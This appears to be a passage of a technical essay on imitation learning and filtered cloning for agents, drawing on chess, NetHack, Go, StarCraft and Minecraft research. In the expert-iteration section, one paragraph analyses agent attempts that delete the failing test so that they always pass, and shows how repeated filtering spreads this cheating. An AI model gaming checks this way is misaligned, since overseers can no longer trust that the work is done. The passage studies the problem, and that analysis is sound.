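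The mistakes were also of a different kind. Yang's experiments count a mistake as an error only if it produces a message on the terminal, as a missing package or a wrong path does. The agent can see from the message that something is wrong and often what to fix, so even an untrained student probably handles many of these errors. In the two-state example, raising r from 0.5 to 0.7 only reduces the time off track from 2.0% to 1.4%. For hidden errors, which an agent rarely repairs, raising r from 0.01 to 0.05 reduces the time off track from 50% to 17%. The same amount of practice can therefore help far more with hidden errors than with errors that produce a message.

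It also matters who made the mistakes and which steps the student copied. Yang's students trained on a stronger model's errors, which may differ from their own, and their training did not mask the mistaken commands. Hu's student trained only on the repairs, many of which it had written itself. Neither group varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

Yang and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's success as a teacher to its habit of checking, which an agent also needs to find a hidden mistake. The agent that ordered nine trophies could have caught its error by rereading the list before it paid.

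Recordings of hidden mistakes are hard to collect because someone has to trace each failure back to its cause. Hu and colleagues could largely automate this because they knew the correct value at every stage of their tasks. A real software project has no such reference values. If an agent writes a leap-year rule that is wrong only for the year 2100 and the tests don't cover that year, the verifier accepts the attempt, and the mistake enters the training data as part of a successful demonstration.

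## Can an imitator outperform its demonstrators?

If one engineer's records contain a wrong leap-year rule, the student won't necessarily learn it, because most of the other engineers' records it trains on may have the rule right. This could make an imitator better than anyone it copied. Yet the usual view is that it can't be. *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (2025) says that imitation learning cannot surpass its demonstrators, while Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis say only that it isn't generally meant to.

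### What the ceiling is

The *demonstrator ceiling* is the claim that an imitator can at best perform as well as the demonstrators it copies. With several demonstrators, this is ambiguous. Suppose five engineers fix 40%, 50%, 55%, 60% and 70% of the bugs they work on. A clone might match one particular engineer, the average of all five (55%) or the best of them (70%), or it might beat them all. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, use their title word only for beating them all:

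$$R(\hat\pi) > \max_i R(\pi_i)$$

where R is expected reward, π̂ is the clone and π₁ to πₖ are the experts.

They prove that a clone can't do this if it samples its actions with the probabilities it learned. The proof assumes unlimited data and that each expert is equally likely to have supplied the action in any situation. The clone's policy is then the average of the experts' policies, so its reward is the average of their rewards:

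$$R(\hat\pi) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(\pi_i) \le \max_i R(\pi_i)$$

In the example, this clone fixes 55% of bugs, well below the best engineer's rate. The proof covers single decisions, but the result extends to whole tasks if the clone sees the full history and each expert supplies the same number of trajectories. Under those conditions, matching the experts' probabilities at every step reproduces the mix of their trajectories.

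*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can outperform the best expert it imitates. The model can cancel out errors that differ between experts, follow whichever expert knows the case at hand, or combine knowledge that no single expert had put together.

### Cancelling errors

Suppose the experts choose the best action 60% of the time and each of four worse actions 10% of the time. A perfect clone learns the same probabilities. If it samples from them, it chooses the best action 60% of the time, but if it always takes the most likely action, it always chooses the best one.

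Developers can adjust this with the *temperature*, τ, which changes the learned probabilities p(a) to

$$p_\tau(a) = \frac{p(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b p(b)^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, and one close to 0 makes the clone take the likeliest action almost every time. Over a task with 20 such decisions, the difference is enormous:

| Temperature | Right on one decision | Right on all 20 |
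|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.004% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 12% |
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 94% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 100% |

Every row has the same weights, so the training objective remains myopic. Choosing the most likely action works like a majority vote among the experts, and it can improve even on a single expert whose mistakes are random.

Abreu and colleagues tested this with facts about fictional people and places, which the model could not have learned elsewhere. Each simulated expert had the right version of only 20% of the facts and a random wrong version of the rest. A GPT-2 model trained on texts from 100 such experts was right more than 80% of the time when it always chose the most likely answer. When it sampled answers at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'.

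### When the experts share a mistake

Voting turns a mistake that most experts make into one that the clone always makes. If 60% of the experts choose the same wrong action at one of the 20 decisions and 40% choose the right one, a clone that always takes the most likely action fails every time, even though it gets the other 19 decisions right.

A wrong action can also be the most likely one without a majority. If 60% of engineers split evenly among six good fixes, at 10% each, and the other 40% all use the same bad one, the bad fix is the most likely. This is a bigger concern for code than for chess, because a program usually has many correct versions.

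The same applies to conduct, and so to the safety argument for imitation. A clone that takes the most likely action never skips a security check that one engineer in ten skips, but it always skips a check that six in ten skip.

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) used Maia-2, a network that predicts which move a player of a given rating would make, to collect over a million chess positions in which weaker players seem to share a mistake. In each position, the network's top prediction for the weakest players was a blunder that lowered the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points, and its top prediction for strong players was the best move. When set to ratings below 1200, the network chose the best move in 14.4% of these positions.

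The network still contained the information needed for better moves. When Jiao and colleagues retrained only its output layer to choose the best move, accuracy at the low setting rose to 82.8%. But unlike a clone trained only on weak players, Maia-2 had also trained on strong players' games and received the right answers during retraining.

Differences in skill between demonstrators can help expose a shared mistake. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) models every demonstrator as a mixture of the same optimal policy and the same poor policy, in different proportions. If so, an action that better demonstrators choose more often than worse ones is more likely under the optimal policy than under the poor one, even if most demonstrators choose something else. But the assumption is strong, and comparing demonstrators doesn't help with a mistake that good and bad ones make equally often.

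### Chess lessons from weak players

Zhang and colleagues tested error cancelling on human games from the chess site Lichess. They trained three 50-million-parameter transformers, called ChessFormers, to continue written records of games. One was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The models received no ratings, no picture of the board and no rules. Each then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish, set to three different strengths.

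The models capped at 1000 and 1300 exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, and both reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. The model capped at 1500 didn't exceed its cap at any temperature.

For the model capped at 1000, the researchers also used Stockfish to judge individual moves:

| Temperature | Chose the engine's top move | Chose one of its top five | Estimated chance of winning |
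|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 56.3% | 37.8% |
| 0.75 | 25.1% | 60.4% | 38.8% |
| 0.001 | 29.6% | 66.9% | 40.0% |

The average gain of about two percentage points came largely from a small number of positions, some with gains of more than five points. That fits the idea that weaker players play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment. If different players blunder in different ways, choosing the most likely move avoids most of those blunders. The model made about 38 moves per game, so the benefit lasted through a fairly long sequence of decisions.

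Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model gained nothing because its training games were less varied. They think a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the difference between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players isn't just random mistakes. This explanation is plausible but not well tested. Moves did vary less in the 1500 dataset, but the researchers could measure this only in positions that occurred over 100 times, which excludes most of the middle game.

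Other chess imitators show a similar pattern. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) report in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that the weakest of the original Maia models seemed to outplay the people they copied. As the demonstrators got stronger, the models improved by less than the demonstrators did. The model of players rated 1900 to 1999 was clearly weaker than those players, except in very fast games that leave little time to plan.

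In a newer experiment, reported in *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained a network on about a billion games between players rated at least 1800, then on games involving players rated at least 2200. Finally, he fine-tuned a separate copy on the games of each of 14 top players, including the world champions Garry Kasparov and Bobby Fischer. The base network scored 1890 on an engine's rating scale, which doesn't correspond to human ratings. All 14 copies stayed within 40 points of that, but 13 had become better at predicting their player's moves. The copies evidently picked up some of the players' preferences without their strength, though more data might help, since each player supplied only thousands of games.

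### Specialists and combined knowledge

A clone can also beat every expert without lowering the temperature, if the experts mostly demonstrate what they are good at. Suppose half of all bugs involve dates and half involve networks. Ana fixes 90% of date bugs and 10% of network bugs, and Ben does the reverse, so each fixes 50% overall. If each supplies half the records for each kind of bug, a clone that samples fixes 50%. If Ana supplies 90% of the records on date bugs and Ben supplies 90% of those on network bugs, the clone fixes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%.

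This escapes the earlier proof because the experts are no longer equally likely to have supplied the action in every situation. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that a clone that samples can beat both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g_a(x) - g_b(x))\big] > 0$$

where r is an expert's expected reward on case x and g is that expert's share of the records for such cases. In other words, the better expert on a case must tend to be the one who demonstrates it. In their experiment, each simulated expert knew just 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough experts who wrote mostly about what they knew, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect.

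Combining knowledge was harder. One expert might know which company a person works for and another where that company is based, but neither alone could say which city the person's employer is in. Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on single facts from all the experts, plus 80,000 two-step facts that each lay within one expert's knowledge. On questions that required facts from two experts, the model was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for a simple guess based on which words tend to occur together.

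When the model wrote down the intermediate fact first, its accuracy rose above 60%. This turns one hard question into two easier ones, each of which some expert could have answered. The result is encouraging for language-model agents, which routinely write out their reasoning. But a long project may require many such combinations. If each combination succeeds 60% of the time, independently of the others, ten in a row succeed only 0.6% of the time.

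### Billions of moves of NetHack

All of this assumes that the clone has learned its experts' behavior well, which doesn't always happen, even with enormous amounts of data. In NetHack, a 1987 computer game, the player explores a dungeon that is different every time. A hand-written program called AutoAscend won a 2021 competition for NetHack-playing programs, and researchers can run it as often as they like to collect demonstrations.

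Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023), in *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, recorded over three billion steps from about 110,000 games played by the AutoAscend bot. The median game took about 27,500 steps. Their best network trained to imitate the bot averaged 1,318 points, compared with AutoAscend's 8,556. Doubling the network's size made the result worse, and adding games helped less and less. However, each training run was limited to 48 hours on one graphics processor, so this was a weak test of what scale could do.

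Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, used much more data, 55 billion recorded steps, and chose a network size to suit it. Playing as a human monk, their best clone scored 7,784. The best earlier score for a method that learned only from recordings was 4,504, while AutoAscend, itself a weak player by human standards, averaged 17,274 in the same role. Scores rose predictably with computing power, but the fitted curve leveled off well below AutoAscend's score.

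The same researchers cloned expert networks in eight Atari games with about a billion steps each. In seven games, the clones reached the expert's average score, and the fitted curves leveled off there. The Breakout expert was superhuman, so its clone's ceiling was also superhuman.

The difference may lie in how much of the expert's information the clone was given. In these Atari games, the screen shows nearly everything the expert used. In NetHack, AutoAscend also keeps a detailed memory of the past. Tuyls and colleagues found that clones predicted its moves better when given up to 4,096 earlier steps. Including the character's inventory, which earlier work had often left out, also helped. The clone therefore can't fully represent the NetHack expert, and more demonstrations alone may never be enough.

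In open-ended work, most language-model students fall short of their teachers too.

### When good play depends on a plan

AutoAscend also switches among eleven strategies, such as fighting or exploring, and ordinary recordings show its moves but not its current strategy. This can leave a clone unable to stay with one plan. Suppose either of two ten-step plans will complete a task if the agent follows it throughout, and half the experts use each. If the clone samples each step separately and its observations don't reveal which plan it has been following, it will stick to one plan for all ten steps 0.2% of the time.

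Piterbarg and colleagues added the strategy to the recordings and trained clones to predict it before choosing a move. This raised the average score of a simpler network from 658 to 931. But it lowered the score of their best network from 1,318 to 1,151, so hidden strategies can't be the whole explanation.

A language-model agent has an advantage here because it can reread its earlier steps. Once it has begun to rewrite a faulty function, the best guide to its next step is what experts did after starting the same kind of rewrite. The agent can then stick with the rewrite and avoid careless mistakes by choosing the most likely action.

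But the agent can't learn from voting whether it chose the right plan. In the earlier example, 70% of experts patch the calling code, although rewriting the faulty function works twice as often. A clone that samples its actions succeeds 52% of the time. One that always takes the most likely action succeeds only 40% of the time, because it never rewrites the function.

A large test against people gives some idea of how much planning matters. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a network called Allie on 91 million human games. Several versions of Allie and a set of Maia models played 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. Against opponents rated about 2500, the versions of Allie performed as follows:

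| How Allie chose its moves | Performance rating |
|---|---|
| Sampled from the learned probabilities | 2136 |
| Always took the likeliest move | 2260 |
| Searched ahead, longer in difficult positions | 2528 |

Choosing the most likely move gained Allie 124 points but still left it far below its opponents. Adding a search over possible continuations closed the gap. The search evaluated them using the network's estimate of who would win, which the network had learned from the results of human games. Allie therefore played better than it did by imitation alone, without seeing better demonstrations, but only by using game outcomes, which the cloning loss does not include.

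Jacob and colleagues found further evidence that strong players' moves depend on planning. Adding search to Maia models made them better at predicting human moves, by up to 0.2 percentage points for players rated around 1100 and 1.1 points for those rated 1900 to 1999. Search also made the models much stronger players. A per-step imitator with enough capacity could in principle learn to do this planning internally, but these networks apparently hadn't learned to do enough of it.

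### Strategies that nobody demonstrated

None of the three routes lets an imitator discover a better strategy that is absent from its data. Voting can only promote an action that experts already choose. If no expert takes an action in a familiar situation, a perfect clone gives it a probability of zero, and changing the temperature leaves it at zero. Following specialists requires someone who already knows what to do, and combining knowledge requires someone to have demonstrated the parts. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover discovering skills, and Zhang and colleagues say their chess results give no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

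Real networks generalize, so they sometimes act in ways no expert did. But what they learned from familiar situations may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) discusses a network that learned from a chess engine's evaluations and plays at a rating of 2750 without searching ahead. In Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions, it falls close to amateur level.

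The cloning loss penalizes departures from the records whether they are good or bad, so training does not reward a clone for doing something new and useful.

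## Outcome reward hidden in the choice of demonstrations

Developers can favor actions that work by choosing which records to train on, even though the cloning loss doesn't reward actions for working. In rejection sampling, a model attempts each task several times, a verifier runs tests on each attempt, and only the attempts that pass go into the training set.

Suppose half of all attempts at the calendar bug include a script, written around step 9, that reproduces the error. Attempts with the script pass 60% of the time, and the others pass 30% of the time. The script appears in two thirds of the accepted attempts, so a clone trained on them writes it more often than the original policy did. The test result at step 30 therefore affects what the clone does at step 9, even though the loss scores each step separately.

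### Why filtered imitation follows the policy gradient

Let R(τ) be 1 if an attempt passes and 0 if it fails, so that the expected reward J is the success rate. Write log π(τ) for the sum of the log-probabilities of the attempt's actions. Failed attempts add nothing to the policy gradient, which leaves

$$\nabla J(\theta) = J(\theta)\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\,\big|\,R(\tau)=1\big]$$

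SFT on the accepted attempts moves the weights in the direction of the expectation on the right. If a policy succeeds 25% of the time, its policy gradient points in the same direction as this SFT update and is a quarter as long.

With many tasks, the match holds if developers attempt each task equally often and keep every success. Keeping only one success per task gives hard tasks more weight. *HyperEyes* (2026), a recipe for search agents, keeps only the shortest success for each query, which also selects for speed.

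The match is exact only while the attempts come from the current weights. Each update changes the policy, so developers have to collect new attempts to keep following the gradient. Ordinary RL also makes failed attempts less likely, but *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) warns that this can wreck a model. Training on successes alone is more stable because its objective has an upper limit.

If a model instead trains on all its own attempts, the expected gradient is zero, because the attempts are sampled from the distribution the model already has. Any expected improvement from self-generated data therefore comes from filtering the attempts.

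A teacher's attempts are different, because the policy gradient averages over the model's own samples, as *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) shows. To get the student's policy gradient from a teacher's attempts, developers would have to weight each one by

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{student}}(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\tau)}$$

An attempt that the teacher produces once in ten tries and the student once in a thousand would get a weight of 0.01, but SFT gives it a weight of 1. The student learns to match the teacher's successes, whether or not it can make the same approach work. It can learn even from unfiltered attempts, because the teacher behaves differently.

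### Two strategies, several rounds

Suppose a policy uses strategies A and B equally often, and A succeeds 20% of the time and B 80%. Of 100 attempts, 10 succeed with A and 40 with B, so B makes up 80% of the accepted data. If a clone that matches this data makes 100 new attempts, 4 succeed with A and 64 with B, which raises B's share of the accepted data to 94%.

| Rounds of filtering and training | Attempts using B | Success rate |
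|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 80% | 68% |
| 2 | 94% | 76% |
| 3 | 98% | 79% |

Each round multiplies the odds of choosing B by four, the ratio of the two success rates. The success rate can't pass 80% unless the policy happens to sample something better.

This cycle is called expert iteration, and it is a form of RL because the agent acts, receives a score, and becomes more likely to do what scored well. Gammelli and colleagues therefore classify filtered cloning as "reinforcement learning via supervised learning". Other papers use names that don't show this connection. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026), a robotics paper, uses the label "SFT" for a baseline that fine-tunes a policy on its own successes from 30 attempts at each task.

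Expert iteration doesn't always replace other RL. *Agent Q* (2024) reports that expert iteration tends to do worse than standard RL. *CUA-Master* (2026), a recipe for agents that use computers, retrains the same base model in several rounds on a growing set of verified trajectories, then uses standard RL to get past a plateau.

Expert iteration also reinforces cheating that the verifier accepts. Suppose 2% of attempts delete the failing test and always pass, while the rest pass 40% of the time. If those pass rates stay the same, two thirds of attempts delete the test after five rounds. Training no longer has the protection that imitation was supposed to offer, even though every round was supervised learning on "successful" demonstrations.

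### How much outcome information gets in

A filter that accepts a share p of attempts can make any behavior at most 1/p times as common. In the SWE-smith dataset of about 25,000 trajectories, 39% solved their task, so keeping only those can make a trick at most 2.6 times as common. A trick that occurs once in a million attempts would still be very rare. Five rounds of filtering and retraining at the same acceptance rate raise the limit to about 110 times, and RL can continue for thousands of updates.

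The sources of training data therefore differ greatly in how much outcomes have shaped them:

| Training data | How outcomes enter |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered human records | Through what people learned from their own results |
| Records of highly skilled people | Past results also determine whose records developers use |
| A teacher's successful attempts | A verifier selects individual attempts |
| The learner's own successes, over several rounds | Each round builds on the results of earlier ones |
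| Attempts by an RL-trained teacher | The teacher's weights reflect the results of a great many attempts |

*AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) selected demonstrators by skill in the strategy game StarCraft II. One agent learned to imitate all the recorded human games, then continued training on games from top players only. It generalized better than agents trained on either set alone.

Mangannavar and colleagues trained a planning agent on attempts by a teacher model, GPT-5-mini, that a verifier had accepted. The agent solved 94.9% of problems in one group of benchmarks, compared with 91.6% for GPT-5-mini. On scheduling and travel planning, it solved 88.8%, compared with 51.5% for GPT-5-mini. The researchers credit the filter, which let the agent copy the teacher's best behavior instead of its average, and the fixed rules that made the agent's easy decisions. They expect qualitatively new strategies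 to require RL.

*Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta's report on a model for consumer hardware, describes demonstrations that outcomes influenced in two ways. The model's developers took demonstrations from RL runs of a larger model, Muse Spark, kept those above a reward threshold and favored those from later stages of training. They then removed the rewards from the records, so the data looked like ordinary demonstrations.

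Some recipes don't filter demonstrations by test results. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) uses a language model to discard attempts that loop, ignore error messages or give up. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) doesn't show its judge the tests, although a judge that reads the terminal output can often detect whether an attempt worked.

Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) went further in *SERA* and trained their final coding agent on unverified trajectories. A teacher model first changed a codebase and described the change in a synthetic request, then tried to reproduce the change from that description. The researchers could verify the second attempt by measuring what share of the lines from the first change it contained. Setting a stricter threshold for that share didn't clearly help with up to 7,400 training examples (p = 0.066), though three runs per condition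 could easily miss a difference of a point or two.

The final agent, trained from Qwen3-32B, resolved 49.5% of issues on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 24.4% for the original model. This is good evidence that an outcome filter isn't necessary. But the teacher (GLM-4.6) and the original Qwen3 model had both been trained with RL, so outcome reward had already shaped the demonstrations and the student.

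### Does filtering improve the agent?

Several groups have compared filtered with unfiltered data. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) used trajectories from SWE-smith. *Dockerless* (2026) ranked attempts with a verifier that doesn't need to run the code, and compared the top 4,000 with 4,000 chosen at random. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) fine-tuned GLM-4.6 on data it had generated itself. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on synthetic command-line tasks.

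| Experiment | Test | Unfiltered | Filtered | Training examples, unfiltered / filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slinko and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | 28.5% | 30.9% | 10,000 / 5,000 |
| *Dockerless* | SWE-bench Verified | 58.2% | 60.6% | 4,000 / 4,000 |
| *daVinci-Agency* | Average of five benchmarks | 20.5% | 42.1% | 1,181 / 1,181 |
| Pi and colleagues | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 12.4% | 5.1% | 264,207 / 83,448 |

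On SWE-bench Verified, the filters added 2.4 points in both experiments, even though one of them halved the amount of data. The much larger gain for GLM-4.6 is hard to interpret. The model scored 40.5% before fine-tuning, and copying its own attempts should have changed little on average. Its fall to 20.5% after training on unfiltered attempts suggests that those attempts differed from its normal behavior or that the training damaged the model, so most of the filter's apparent benefit was preventing that drop.

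Pi and colleagues think their filter hurt performance because failed attempts show errors and recovery. But the filter also removed more than two thirds of the data, and their models kept improving with more data. A language model wrote the tests, often without a reference solution, so some rejected attempts may have been correct.

Filtering by success also shifts the data toward easy tasks. In *Terminal-World* (2026), removing failed attempts hurt performance more than shrinking the dataset did, perhaps because the failures covered harder tasks. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that success filters can remove failed installations and dead ends that could teach an agent to diagnose problems.

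Selecting tasks by difficulty can counteract this shift. *SWE-Master* trained only on correct attempts, and excluding tasks that the teacher always or never solved raised the student's score from 54.2% to 57.8%. The tasks the teacher never solved had no correct attempts to train on, so the gain must have come from dropping those it always solved. RL with an average-score baseline drops such tasks automatically, since a task gets no weight when every attempt succeeds.

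Filtering demonstrations by outcome sometimes reduces the amount of training data without improving accuracy. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), a teacher took over attempts that a student had begun. On two benchmarks, keeping only the failed attempts that the teacher turned into successes gave about the same accuracy as keeping everything, with roughly half the training text.

### Judging steps instead of whole attempts

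A failed attempt can consist mostly of sensible steps. Slinko and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet label every step of 5,000 failed attempts, without telling it the attempts had failed. They then trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model on these attempts. They excluded the steps labeled harmful from the loss but kept them in the state, as other researchers had done with repaired mistakes.

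| Training data | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| 5,000 failures | 28.5% |
| 5,000 failures, harmful steps masked | 29.7% |
| 5,000 successes | 30.9% |
| 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures | 28.5% |
| 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures, harmful steps masked in the failures | 32.2% |

With masking, the failed attempts helped slightly instead of hurting. But the gain over training on successes alone was only 1.3 points, and two training runs of the same recipe differ by about 1.1 points on average. The critic's labels were also poor. On steps that people had checked, it found only 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of its "harmful" labels were wrong. Masking steps in the successful attempts as well lowered the score to 29.4%, possibly because it removed useful steps.

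The method replaces some outcome information with the judgment of a critic, which compares each step with the solution path it rates as ideal. This resembles approval-based training. However, the critic evaluates finished attempts, so a later error message can influence its label for an earlier edit. The best version of the method also still uses test results to decide which attempts to mask.

The row for unmasked failures is the most informative about the role of outcome reward. Training on these failures produced about nine tenths of the improvement that training on successes did, so most of what this student learned from its teacher evidently didn't depend on choosing attempts that worked.

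### Does SFT learn a reward anyway?

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, argue that SFT is more than imitation because it implicitly learns a reward for every token. A language model gives each possible next token a score, Q, and converts the scores into probabilities. Let V(s) be the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over all tokens in state s, and define an implied reward r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′), where s′ is the next state. Then

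$$\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

When we add this up over a whole answer, all the V terms except the first and last cancel. Li and colleagues use this to prove that minimizing the SFT loss is equivalent to a particular form of inverse RL, which looks for a reward that explains the expert's behavior. The proof assumes no discounting, no extra penalty on the reward, and a next state that is just the old text plus the chosen token. The last assumption doesn't generally hold for an agent, because its next state also contains whatever the computer returns.

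Even where the proof applies, the implied reward doesn't measure success. Many rewards explain the same behavior, because adding Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at every step, for any function Φ of the state, leaves the best policy unchanged. One such reward is log π, the log-probability the clone assigns to each action. Suppose 70% of experts patch the calling code and 30% rewrite the faulty function, but rewriting works twice as often. Patching still gets a higher reward, by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The equivalence therefore doesn't show that unfiltered SFT uses outcomes, or that the trained model pursues a reward.

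The implied reward can still be useful. Li and colleagues rewarded each token by how much its log-probability had risen during the second half of SFT, then used RL to maximize the total. This improved four models on instruction-following tests. The RL step credits each token with the rewards of later ones, so it isn't myopic, but it adds no information about whether an answer succeeded.

### Which results count as evidence for imitation alone

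How the expert acquired its skill doesn't matter to the question of how well copying works over long tasks. Foster and colleagues' walking robots and the agent that worked on research papers for 733 turns both show that a per-step loss can transfer long-task behavior from one policy to another.

An agent has acquired such behavior without outcome reward at any stage only if neither the demonstrators nor the student's starting model went through RL and nobody selected the demonstrations by their results. Pomerleau's driving network meets these conditions, as do the chess models trained on ordinary players' games, when they choose moves without search. The NetHack clones also meet them, because the program they imitated was written by hand. These agents handle long sequences of decisions, but the chess models reached only about the level of a 1500-rated player, and the best NetHack clone scored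 less than half as much as its demonstrator.

None of the language-model agents described here clearly meets all three conditions. SERA and the students trained on failed attempts come close because their training data wasn't filtered for success, but they still learned from teachers that may have gained much of their skill through RL. Their results show that developers can pass on long-task skills without rewarding the student, but they don't show that developers can produce those skills without first rewarding some model.

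## Games, driving and robots before and after reinforcement learning

Tests of agents trained only by imitation, such as the NetHack clones, show how far copying got but not what was missing. For some systems, developers tested a policy trained to imitate people, then trained it further with RL and tested it again. A higher score after RL shows what the imitator hadn't learned yet, but it doesn't prove that imitation had reached its limit, because RL also added computing time.

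### Go with and without human games

The Go program AlphaGo began with behavior cloning. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it predicted the human move in 57.0% of new positions. They then copied its weights into a second network, which they improved with the policy gradient by having it play against earlier versions of itself. The reward was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 before the end of the game.

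When both networks played without search, the RL version won more than 80% of its games against the imitation-trained network. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations per move, while the best earlier network trained only by supervised learning had won 11%.

The complete program searched through possible continuations and needed a network to suggest which moves to examine. It still played better with the imitator's suggestions than with the RL network's, presumably because people consider several promising moves while RL concentrates on the single best one. Estimates of who was ahead, however, were better when based on the RL network's games.

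In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues then trained a program, AlphaGo Zero, without any human games. It was given only the rules and started with random moves. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol 100–0. The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. This network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered standard corner sequences from professional play and eventually preferred previously unknown variations.

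DeepMind (2017) described AlphaGo Zero as its own teacher, and its training did include step-by-step imitation. In each position, the program ran a search of 1,600 simulations guided by the network, and the search usually chose better moves than the network alone. Training then minimized, apart from a term that keeps the weights small,

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a q_a \log p_a$$

where p is the network's probability for each move, q is the search's, v is the network's forecast of the result and z is the actual result. The second term is the cloning loss with the search as the expert. Because the search used v to judge positions, and v came from the results of games, the expert improved along with the network. A per-step loss can therefore take a policy beyond every human player, but in this case only because outcomes kept improving the expert.

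### StarCraft II

StarCraft II players build bases and armies in real time, over thousands of actions. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained agents called AlphaStar on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. They then trained the agents further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6200.

The resulting imitators had an average rating of 3699, higher than 84% of ranked human players but only a little above 3500, the minimum rating for the players they had copied. After 44 days of RL against a varied set of other agents, the final versions had ratings between 5835 and 6275 and outranked 99.8% of players.

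A smaller experiment, with one map and one type of army, measured the contributions of human data and RL separately. Its ratings use a different scale, on which the game's easiest built-in opponent scores 418.

| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| RL without human data | 149 |
| Imitation alone | 936 |
| RL starting from the imitator | 1020 |
| The same, plus a penalty for departing from the imitator | 1400 |
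| The same, plus guidance toward strategies from human games | 1540 |

To explain why training without human data gave poor results, Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight on the ground. Aircraft might be better, but building and using them well takes a precise sequence of choices over thousands of steps. Clumsy attempts make the agent lose more often, so RL trains it to avoid aircraft before it can learn to use them.

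Starting from the imitator helped surprisingly little on its own. The penalty for departing from it added much more. With the penalty, training maximizes

$$J(\theta) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D(\pi_{\text{imitator}}(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s))\big]$$

where J is the expected reward, D measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The agent keeps trying human strategies long enough for RL to improve them. The penalty makes departures costly without forbidding them, so a new behavior can still take over if it earns enough reward.

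### The long way to a diamond pickaxe

Making a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft requires a long chain of preparation. A player chops wood to make planks, a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe, mines stone with that pickaxe, and needs a furnace and iron tools before mining diamonds. A proficient player usually takes more than 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to finish.

Many people post videos of their games, but the videos don't record which keys they pressed. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) hired players and recorded about 2,000 hours of their screens, key presses and mouse movements. They used this data to train a model to infer each action from the frames before and after it. They then used the model to label the actions in 70,000 hours of online video, and trained another model to imitate the players in those videos.

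In an hour of play, or 72,000 actions, the clone made an average of 0.19 crafting tables, compared with 5.44 for the hired players. Further cloning on recordings of people building a simple house got the agent as far as making stone tools, which takes a proficient player about 2,790 actions.

The researchers then used RL with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The agent started as a clone that had trained further on videos of the early game, then made about 1.3 million ten-minute attempts. The table shows how often the agent and proficient people obtained each item within ten minutes.

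| Item | People | Agent after imitation and RL |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | 57% | Over 80% |
| Diamond | 15% | Almost 20% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 12% | 2.5% |

RL also changed how the agent played. It explored caves, mined in efficient patterns, went back to crafting tables it had placed earlier and burned its wooden pickaxes as fuel once it moved on to iron tools. It was still much worse than people at the final step.

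RL from random weights earned almost no reward. Chopping one log takes 60 consecutive steps of attacking the tree. At 20 steps per second, a policy that attacks with probability one-half on each step would need about 3.7 billion years on average to chop one log, even if it always faced a tree.

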